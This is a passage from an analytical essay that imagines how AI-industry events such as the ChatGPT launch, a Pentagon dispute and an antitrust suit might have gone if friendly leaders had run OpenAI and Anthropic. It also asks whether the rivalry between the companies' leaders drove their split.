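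A feud could do the most damage by preventing small exchanges of that kind. Each is worth little on its own, so a bit of awkwardness is enough to prevent it, and nobody notices when it doesn't happen. But staff can make these exchanges without their bosses. The companies' tests of each other's models in 2025 and the weeks of joint work before September suggest that people below the top do talk.

### If they were friends

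If two good friends had taken over the companies in 2021, with the same investors, products and competitors (Google, Musk and China), most of these events would have looked much the same.

| Event | With friends in charge |
|---|---|
| OpenAI hurries out ChatGPT | Very likely the same, unless a friend had mentioned that Claude was months away |
| The race to file for a listing | The same |
| New Delhi | They hold hands |
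| The Pentagon dispute | Less bitter, and possibly a common front |
| The call to slow down | Perhaps some weeks earlier |
| The UN Security Council | The same |
| The antitrust suit | The same, with friendlier messages for the plaintiffs to find |
| The statement on cryptography | The same |

The Pentagon dispute might have gone differently if Amodei and Altman had been friends. They might have spoken before the deadline and refused the same two uses together, and no leaked post about Altman would have soured the last days of the talks. The Pentagon would have had less leverage with two suppliers refusing instead of one, although Google or Musk could still have sold it a model. But competitors who jointly refuse to serve a customer risk breaking antitrust law. The 2023 approach about merging the companies might also have gone differently, although a friend of Altman's would have been unlikely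 to want his job the week he lost it.

One weakness of the experiment is that friends in these jobs might not stay friends. Amodei and Brockman began as friends, and so did Altman and Musk. People easily believe the worst of a rival when billions of dollars and the future of a technology depend on beating him. Some of the enmity may therefore come from the race, in which case replacing the men would only postpone it.

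The experiment also starts too late to include the feud's largest effect. If Amodei had trusted Altman and got on with Brockman in 2020, he might well have stayed at OpenAI. Anthropic would then not have existed, and Altman would not have heard rumours about it two years later. OpenAI would have kept the team behind GPT-3 and had one fewer serious competitor. It is hard to say whether AI would have advanced more slowly, since a united OpenAI would have been stronger and Google would still have been chasing it.
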